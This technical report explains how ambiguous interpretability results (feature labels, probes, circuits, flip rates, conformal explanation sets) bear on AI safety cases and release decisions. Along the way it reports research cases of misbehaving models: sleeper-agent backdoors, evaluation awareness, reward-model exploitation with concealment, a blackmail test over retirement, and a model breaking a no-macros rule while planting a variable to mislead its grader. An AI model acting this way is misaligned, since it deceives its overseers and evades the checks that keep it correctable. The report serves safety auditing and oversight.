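# Acting on ambiguous interpretability evidence in safety cases and deployment decisions

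## What interpretability tools report and how their results can be ambiguous

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Developers design a large language model's training, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and external tests show only how it behaved on the inputs testers tried. Interpretability tools instead read the model's internal numbers. Developers have begun to use these tools before releasing models. Anthropic used one in the pre-deployment audit of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

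Interpretability results are often unclear. A tool may find something odd in the internals of a model that is due for release, and two or three explanations may seem reasonable, but someone still has to decide whether to approve the release. Waiting for certainty has downsides too, and it may not work, because some of these ambiguities can't be resolved by collecting more data of the same kind.

### What the tools return

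A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a model into three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Much of the ambiguity in interpretability results comes from reporting a hypothesis without testing it.

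Interpretability tools usually report features, which are directions or units inside the model that are active when some concept is present in the text or the computation. Single neurons make poor features because they often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and most of the numbers in $z$ are zero. The training does not name the features. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a person or another model later looks at the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common, which becomes the feature's label. An auditor therefore receives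 a number for how strongly the feature is active and a label that summarizes other passages where it was active.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property the researcher has chosen in advance. To detect deception, for example, the researcher collects activations from examples with and without it and trains the probe to tell them apart. The probe then gives each new activation a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", which are model organisms (models with a known, planted flaw) trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. A simple linear probe separated triggered from untriggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it almost always ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one. But a high AUROC shows only that the information is present in the activation.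 The model may never use it, since activations also carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with producing one behaviour. They present it as a diagram, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for only 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour.

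The newest kind of output is ordinary prose. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original, and the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained,

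$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average; the trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions are easy to read, and they also contain invented details. Run on a text about Korean historical records, the tool produced the title of a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. Those checks, however, covered statements about the input text, which anyone can compare with the transcript. Statements about what the model is thinking have no transcript to compare with.

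All of these outputs show only correlations until somebody intervenes on the model. Ablation means switching an internal component off to see whether behaviour changes. Steering means pushing a component up or down, for instance by changing the activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard, because a wrong explanation would have failed it. However, steering can disturb several features at once, and an ablation that changes nothing may only mean that the model has a second route to the same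 behaviour.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

People call a result ambiguous in at least four different situations, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

Sometimes several explanations fit the same data. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm these networks learn. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, based on different mathematics. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader framework that includes them. Careful researchers disagreed for two years about toy networks they could study in detail, and large models are harder to analyze. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random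 starting points often share fewer than half of their features, though the common and clear-cut ones tend to recur. Two competent analysts could therefore report different features for the same model.

A different problem arises when a result has only one proposed explanation and there is little reason to believe it. This usually happens with feature labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examines 722 features labelled by human annotators. The annotators had used only 235 distinct labels, and one of these, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Their notes show that these features were not interchangeable: some were active in algebra, others predicted words such as "are" and "were", and one note reads "not sure if spurious". A tool that reports only the label omits this information.

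Some pipelines grade their labels. The one in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a scale from 5, for a precise and nearly complete account, down to 2 for a "vague umbrella label" and 1 for an unrelated list. The reliability of such a grade depends on who or what assigns it, and on the question. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience in the field independently judged explanations of 40 features. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether an explanation was plausible, but only 70.0% of the time on which of three relations (equivalent, shift or break) it involved. The range of text tested also matters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that existing evaluations check a label against text in one language, so they don't show whether it holds for the same content in another.

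In other cases, researchers accept the signal but disagree about what it means. The best-documented dispute concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. This matters for release decisions because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated descriptions of the activations there, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts to look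 more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they deny that the experiments identify this state as a belief about being tested. A state that encoded the artificial feel of a prompt, or the formatting of a benchmark, would have responded to the same manipulations in the same way. On the evidence so far, they seem to be right. The dispute may matter somewhat less for a release decision than for theory, since on either reading the model's internals differ between tests and real use, and its behaviour might differ too. How worried to be still depends on the answer, because a model that notices odd formatting is much less concerning than one that behaves well because it believes it is being tested.

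In a smaller case from the same audit, the auditors gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them as the model registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A second method, an attribution graph (a diagram of which features influenced which), confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more heavily than on the tool. The graph shows where the answer came from, but not whether "deception" is a fair description of giving that answer without mentioning the conflict.

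Finally, a tool may find nothing, either because nothing is there or because the tool missed it. A feature can fail to fire on its own concept because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" does. The choice of layer can matter as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model organism trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Descriptions taken just before the model's midpoint mentioned those flaws. Descriptions taken two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned particular biases of the model.

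In one safety test from the same work, a simulated company plans to retire the model, which has the means to blackmail the engineer responsible. The model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet the internal measure flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading of the text did. The measure sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Sparse sampling does not fully explain the misses, however, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

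When researchers trace circuits in a replacement model, a more readable stand-in that imitates the original, the absence of a deception circuit in the stand-in does not establish its absence in the original. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what the search covered, for example that researchers found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claiming that none exists. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator may take the lack of an alarming description as exoneration.

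### Safety cases and the people who decide

Such evidence would ideally end up in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case has four components. The objective is the claim to establish, which in the paper's illustrative sketch is that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument explains why the objective holds, the evidence supports each step of the argument, and the scope defines the use by specifying who has access, with which safeguards, and for how long. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so an unclear interpretability result on which the argument depends counts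 against release until someone addresses it.

In the process that Buhl and colleagues propose, which borrows from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, the developer writes the safety case and a reviewer, ideally an outside auditor, looks for weaknesses in it. The developer's board then makes the decision, or a regulator does where the law gives it that power. The regulator may also act as the reviewer. The decision-maker is therefore usually several steps removed from the person who ran the interpretability tool. For example, the board may read only one label for a feature when the researcher knows that two others fitted about equally well.

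### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model that writes software. During testing, a feature activates while the model edits code, and the labelling tool produces three candidate labels for it.

| Candidate label | Confidence | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.50 | The model is writing in a part that the prompt suggests, which is probably harmless |
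| Evaluation awareness | 0.30 | The model has recognised a test, so its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use |
| Concealment | 0.20 | The model is hiding something about its edit from the user |

The developer can release the model in full, release it to a restricted group with monitoring, or withhold it. Full release looks sensible if the feature is about role-play but could be a serious mistake if it is about concealment. Withholding the model guards against concealment, but it deprives users of a useful product if the feature is about role-play. A restricted release has drawbacks in either case, but it limits the damage if the feature is about concealment.

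The confidences add up to 1 because the example supposes that exactly one label is right. In real cases, more than one can be. In Anthropic's pre-deployment audit of another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors examined a training transcript in which the model had been told not to use macros. It used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of the script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to a presumed grader and to the variable as a trick to mislead that grader, so the labels "evaluation awareness" and "concealment" both fit.

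Even in the simple version, if a report gave only the most likely label, the person signing would read that the feature means role-play, although the tool's confidence of 0.50 implies that this label is as likely to be wrong as right. The developer has also not checked how often a label with a confidence of 0.50 is correct, or whether another analyst with a different but equally defensible set-up would have got the same three labels.

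## Measuring how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices

Before looking for the circuit behind a behaviour, an analyst has to choose which example prompts to use, how to switch a component off, how to score the effect, and how large an effect must be to count. Usually more than one choice is defensible. If another defensible choice would have led to a different explanation, the person deciding on a release should know that. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often such choices change the explanation, mostly with circuits in small language models.

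### Why one behaviour can have several explanations

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a model is identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the criteria that researchers set. For example, the criteria might require a circuit to reproduce the behaviour and respond correctly to interventions.

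According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues tested this in 2025 on networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, such as XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and enumerated the candidate explanations. They tried finding a circuit first and then working out what it computes, and they tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Neither of these usual methods gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the function without error, one circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and several different algorithms matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

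Testing on more inputs does not solve this. *how far can observation take us*, part of a series of forum posts about a similarly tiny network, compares candidate circuits only by their inputs and outputs. This comparison was not enough to identify a single circuit, even with inputs well beyond those the network was trained on.

Toy networks might be a special case, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same thing in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a standard test called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a circuit that could do this with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits got every example right. One had 1,158 connections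 and the other 1,289, and they had 96 in common. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%.$$

The penalty explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues dropped it and ran the search 20 times from different random starting points, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 of 6,560 connections appeared in every circuit.

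They also looked for an essential core and narrowed the circuits to three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. Cutting any one of the three from the intact model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. An auditor who ablated components one at a time would therefore have concluded that none of the three mattered.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. To a first approximation, a model's output is a sum of contributions from its connections. The number of possible subsets of connections grows exponentially with the number of connections, which means that many different subsets add up to nearly the same total. A near match is good enough because the model only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. They still regard each circuit as meaningful, but as one of many valid ones. Their main test shows that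 each circuit can do the task alone, but not that the intact model relies on it.

### How much circuits change when the analysis is repeated

Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Real analyses use a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, which adds ordinary sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey. For each connection $e$ the analyst runs the model on a prompt $x$, replaces the value that passes along $e$ with the value it would have had on an altered prompt $x'$, and records how much the output measure $Y$ changes:

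$$S(e,x,x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the value on $e$ when the model reads $x$. The analyst averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

The scores vary widely across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its mean. Exact scores take too much computation for large models, so most researchers use a fast approximation. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A modest change in the prompts can therefore push a connection above or below the cut-off.

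Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from different resamples had an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Changing the method could lower the overlap much further. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a year later than a given one, seven reasonable settings produced circuits of 10 to 33 connections. One of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical one. Their error rates were almost identical, 0.20 and 0.19, so an analyst using the usual quality check would not have noticed the difference.

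Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability does not prove non-identifiability, since better methods or more data might remove some of it. They recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average result in their own resampling experiments falls below that threshold. The measure is somewhat harsh because it counts every connection equally, so a circuit whose core connections stay the same but whose peripheral ones change would score badly.

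Some of the variation is fixable, so it helps to know its sources. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three.

The first is resampling, and here a better scoring method helps. The leading approximation moves the input from $x_0$ to $x_1$ in $K$ small steps and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation $a$. Their version weights each gradient by the change that took place in that step:

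$$\text{older: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{newer: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k),$$

where $M$ is the output measure. They prove that in a simple additive model the newer score always ranks components by their true effect, and that the older one does not. In experiments on four models, the newer score generally gave circuits that overlapped as much across resamples as the older one's, or more.

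Rephrasing the prompt is a harder problem. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the circuits clustered by sentence template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they formed two groups with almost no overlap between them. More data will not remove this variation, because the model handles the templates differently. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits fairly little, with an overlap of 0.80, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which probably hides the difference. Since people can phrase a request in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, or predict how steering it will affect prompts with unfamiliar templates.

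The third source, variation in a circuit's score from one prompt to the next, is mostly an artefact of how the score is calculated. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it becomes very large on prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero.

Changes in a circuit under resampling and under rephrasing call for different responses from someone deciding on a release. If the circuit changes under resampling, the analyst can collect more prompts or use a better method. If it changes under rephrasing, the explanation covers only the kinds of prompt analyzed, and users will write other kinds.

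### Flip rate and modal share

Decision-makers usually see a statement about the model that someone derived from a circuit, rather than the circuit itself, and two quite different circuits might lead to the same statement. In an experiment from August 2026, a single researcher measured how often the statement itself changes. The researcher asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same statement in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

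The researcher published the plan before running the experiment. It covered seven analytic choices, including the metric, the ablation method and the random seed, and every option came from a published implementation. The options combined into 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices, all for GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. A fixed program then turned the circuit from each specification into a standard statement about properties such as the circuit's size and the layers it occupied.

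Two numbers summarise the results. Suppose $N$ specifications produce a claim, and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$. The modal share is the share that produce the most common claim,

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N},$$

and the flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, produce different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose the developer in the invented coding model example reruns the labelling with ten defensible specifications and records the top label each time.

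| Top label | Specifications | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 7 | 21 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2 | 1 |
| Concealment | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the ten specifications favour role-play, so the modal share is 0.7. The ten specifications form 45 pairs, of which 22 agree, so the flip rate is 23/45, or about 0.51. Two analysts who chose different specifications at random would therefore disagree slightly more often than they agreed. Reporting only the modal share would sound fairly reassuring and would leave out this disagreement.

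In the real experiment, 7,561 specifications produced a claim. The flip rate was 73.2%, the modal share was 41.1%, and the two most common claims contradicted each other. Standardizing the metric was the most effective fix, but it still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

The researcher proposes a rule for when a claim is fit to file. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$, the share of defensible analyses that may disagree, and file the claim only if $\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$. The protocol has five steps:

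1. List the analytic choices and the options a competent analyst could defend for each, with a citation for every option.
2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim. It must always give the same output for the same circuit, which rules out using a language model.
3. Run the specifications and compute the modal share and the flip rate.
4. File the claim only if the modal share is at least $1-\alpha$.
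5. Report both numbers, how many specifications failed under each option, and separate results for any groups that the totals combine.

The role-play claim would fail at a tolerance of 5%, because all ten specifications in the invented example would have to agree and they do not. The GPT-2 claim would pass only at a tolerance of about 59%, which no assessor would plausibly accept.

The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which settings are right. But the developer draws up the list of options and could raise the modal share by including many near-copies of a favourable one, which the citation requirement only partly limits. A high modal share also doesn't make a claim true, since every specification might share the same mistake. Estimating how often a reported answer is right requires cases with known answers and a different statistical method. The rule also treats all minority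 claims alike, although one specification in ten pointing to concealment is more worrying than one in ten pointing to another harmless label.

The 73% figure is limited evidence because it comes from one researcher, one small model and one task. More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim, and the failures were spread unevenly across the metrics. One of the software library's seven documented search objectives did not run on the library's own standard task.

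The largest problem is circuit size. The specifications produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections, and size was part of the claim, so many claims differed only because the circuits differed in size. Comparing only circuits of the same size cuts the flip rate to about 27%, which is still above the threshold the researcher set in advance. This is probably the fairer figure for readers who care more about what a circuit does than how big it is.

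The researcher also ran random circuits through the same program as a comparison.

| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

With up to 200 connections, discovered circuits led to more consistent claims than random ones, so the method does pick up something real about the model. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits were more consistent. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because large random circuits are probably all spread across the model in much the same way and so lead to the same claim every time. At 5,000 connections and above, every circuit led to the same claim, whether discovered or random, so agreement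 at those sizes is uninformative.

A larger model could give better or worse results. The researcher has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, with fewer random seeds and success criteria written in advance. The researcher had not run it when the first results came out.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

All of this might matter less if the different circuits did the same thing equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this is roughly the case.

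One study used a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, the model should produce D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band, extracted using fresh samples of tokens, had an overlap of 0.39. Circuits for different bands looked specialised, but their average overlap was hardly lower, at 0.37.

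Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did. They took the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band, added them to the core common to all, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the connections' own band, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five conditions closed 99% of the gap between the core and a full circuit, except in the smallest model, which was bad at the task. In the same four models, swapping internal activations between bands made the output follow the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. The researchers call the apparent differences "phantom specialization". A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

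A test that finds no difference is only convincing if it could have found one. Small transformers were therefore trained on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests that had earlier found no difference now found a clear one. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

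The researcher behind the GPT-2 experiment doesn't accept this as an explanation of the flips. Interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right, and the GPT-2 circuits agreed on only 60% of examples. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here kappa was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 59.7%. The circuits were right about similar numbers of examples, but not the same examples.

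This is a good reply, though it proves less than it seems to. A third of the GPT-2 circuits had only ten connections, and at the low end accuracy was 51%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Broken circuits can be expected to fail on different examples, so their disagreement is little evidence about circuits that work. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%, which is harder to attribute to broken circuits.

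Bayat Makou and colleagues report a comparable figure, but they did not correct it for chance. Outside the smallest model, pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits were typically right 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of examples, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The raw agreement therefore adds almost no support to their case, which depends on the tests of transfer and swapping.

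Another difference is that Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas the GPT-2 experiment changed the method. Both results could be right, because circuits found by one method on different data may be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not. Developers and auditors are likely to use different methods, so the GPT-2 result, despite its flaws, is probably closer to their situation.

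Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers usually score circuits. Researchers keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even connections that the search rejected. For the common core in the largest model, this raised measured accuracy by 85 percentage points. Anyone given a circuit with a high accuracy score should ask which connections were active during the test.

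Analysts can also make a circuit more reliable with fairly little extra work by repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only connections that appeared in most of their repeated runs, accuracy rose by about five percentage points. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, a method that likewise builds on the consensus of many circuits.

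### When the model is unsure of its answer

Some cases may have more alternative explanations than others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Qwen3-32B is given a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and removing a group of 18 neurons makes the model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons would work equally well.

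The experiments used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, which came from three families and had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 has only $2^{12} = 4096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz overwrote the neurons with the values they took when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). This switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

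The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were much more common when the right answer initially had a smaller lead over the other answer in the model's scores (logits). Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead.

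That makes sense, since a small push is enough to change a close decision, and many different sets of neurons can provide it. But Yavuz calls the finding exploratory, and chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at results from one of the models. There were at most 11 questions per model, and the easy and hard questions may have differed in other ways. If the pattern holds up, it is inconvenient for safety work, because a unique explanation would be least likely for borderline behaviour, where a model only just refuses a request or only just tells the truth.

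An earlier experiment in the same work shows why the choice of control matters. In a smaller model, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions made practically no difference. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about Paris or any other particular city. Yavuz therefore recommends that anyone presenting such a group also report what happens when the values come from other, similar inputs, how many neurons are enough, and how close the model's decision was before the intervention.

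### When several explanations are harmless

Whether it matters that a behaviour has several explanations depends on what the decision-maker wants to do with them.

Disagreement between labels is harmless if they would all lead to the same action. In the invented example, suppose the developer would choose a restricted release for either evaluation awareness or concealment. Of the 23 pairs of specifications that disagree, only two disagree between those labels, and the developer can ignore them. The other 21 disagree between role-play and one of those more worrying labels, so the flip rate for the action is 21/45, or 0.47. This is only slightly lower than the 0.51 for labels, and the developer still does not have an answer to rely on. A flip rate for actions is usually more useful to the person signing than a flip rate for labels, but it requires the developer to decide in advance which action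 each label would lead to.

Finding several circuits for the same behavior is fairly harmless if the claim is only about what the model computes and tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues show that the circuits are interchangeable. A report could then describe the computation they share and say that the exact list of connections is arbitrary.

Multiple routes to the same behaviour are a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove that behaviour or monitor for it. If a model has two routes to concealing something from a user, disabling one may change nothing, and a monitor on one will miss the other. The three connections that Chen and colleagues found show how misleading it can be to test one component at a time. Multiple routes also weaken the argument that a model is safe because it solves a task by a harmless route, since a harmful route may exist alongside it, and a search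 that stops at the first good circuit would miss it. The overlap penalty that Chen and colleagues used would suit this problem because it forces the search away from circuits already found.

### Whether explanations survive retraining

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model. But developers train new versions, and each training run starts from different random numbers, set by a seed. An explanation that took months to establish might not apply to the next version.

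It is not obvious what it would mean for an explanation of one model to apply to another. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* raises the question of when two models can count as having the same circuit. The parts might do the same job but sit in different layers, or appear at the same stage of training but connect differently. For safety purposes, the job probably matters most, although a monitor attached to a particular layer also depends on the location.

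*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provides some encouraging evidence. It follows circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithm stayed stable in that study while the individual components that carried it out changed. The study covers different training stages and model sizes, but not repeated runs with different seeds.

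There is less evidence about how changing a model's seed affects its explanation. The low overlap between sparse autoencoders with different seeds comes from changing the tool's seed while keeping the model fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the model's seed in their two-rule experiment, training ten otherwise identical transformers. Seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In six of those, copying depended on the attention heads and the memorised table on the multilayer perceptrons, the other main kind of component in the same layers. The seventh failed that check, so its internal arrangement differed despite the same training recipe and nearly the same behaviour. These were tiny models on an artificial task, and the proportion could be very different in a large model. Until somebody measures it, a developer who retrains a model has good reason to repeat the analysis instead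 of reusing the old explanation.

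## Reporting a set of explanations with a known error rate

Flip rate and modal share don't measure how often an answer is right. To measure that, a developer needs features whose right labels are already known. With enough of these, the developer can report an explanation set (all the labels that the evidence has not ruled out) and its coverage. Coverage is the share of sets built the same way that contain the right label.

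The standard method is conformal prediction, which works with any tool that scores candidate answers, even one that is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A bad tool produces large sets, but they still reach the stated coverage.

### How split conformal prediction works

The simplest version leaves the tool unchanged and uses a separate collection of calibration cases with known answers. Campos, Cálem and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors*, set out the procedure in three steps:

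1. Give each of the $n$ calibration cases a score that is high when the tool gave the right answer a low probability. A common choice is 1 minus that probability.
2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$.
3. For a new case $x$, score every candidate answer $y$ in the same way and keep those that score no higher than the threshold:

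$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

In the invented coding model example, suppose the developer has 99 features with labels it trusts. For 90% coverage, the developer uses the 90th smallest score, because $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If that score is 0.75, the set keeps every label with a confidence of at least 0.25. For 95% coverage, the developer uses the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set keeps every label with a confidence of at least 0.15.

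| Candidate label | Confidence | Score | In the 90% set? | In the 95% set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation awareness | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment | 0.20 | 0.80 | No | Yes |

The choice of error rate therefore determines whether the board reads the word "concealment". Each set meets its stated standard, but a developer who saw both could pick the more reassuring one. The coverage figure holds only if the developer chooses the error rate before seeing the result.

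A report can reduce this problem by giving the coverage level at which each label enters the set. Suppose 92 of the 99 calibration scores are below 0.80. Concealment then enters the set once the position in step 2 reaches 93, which happens at any coverage above 92%. Readers can then see that the 90% set excluded concealment by a small margin.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, give the short proof that the method works. Add the new feature's score for its right label to the 99 calibration scores, which makes 100. If the new feature is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score is then exactly 90 in 100.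 In general,

$$P\big(y^* \in C(x)\big) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $y^*$ is the right label.

### Limits of the guarantee

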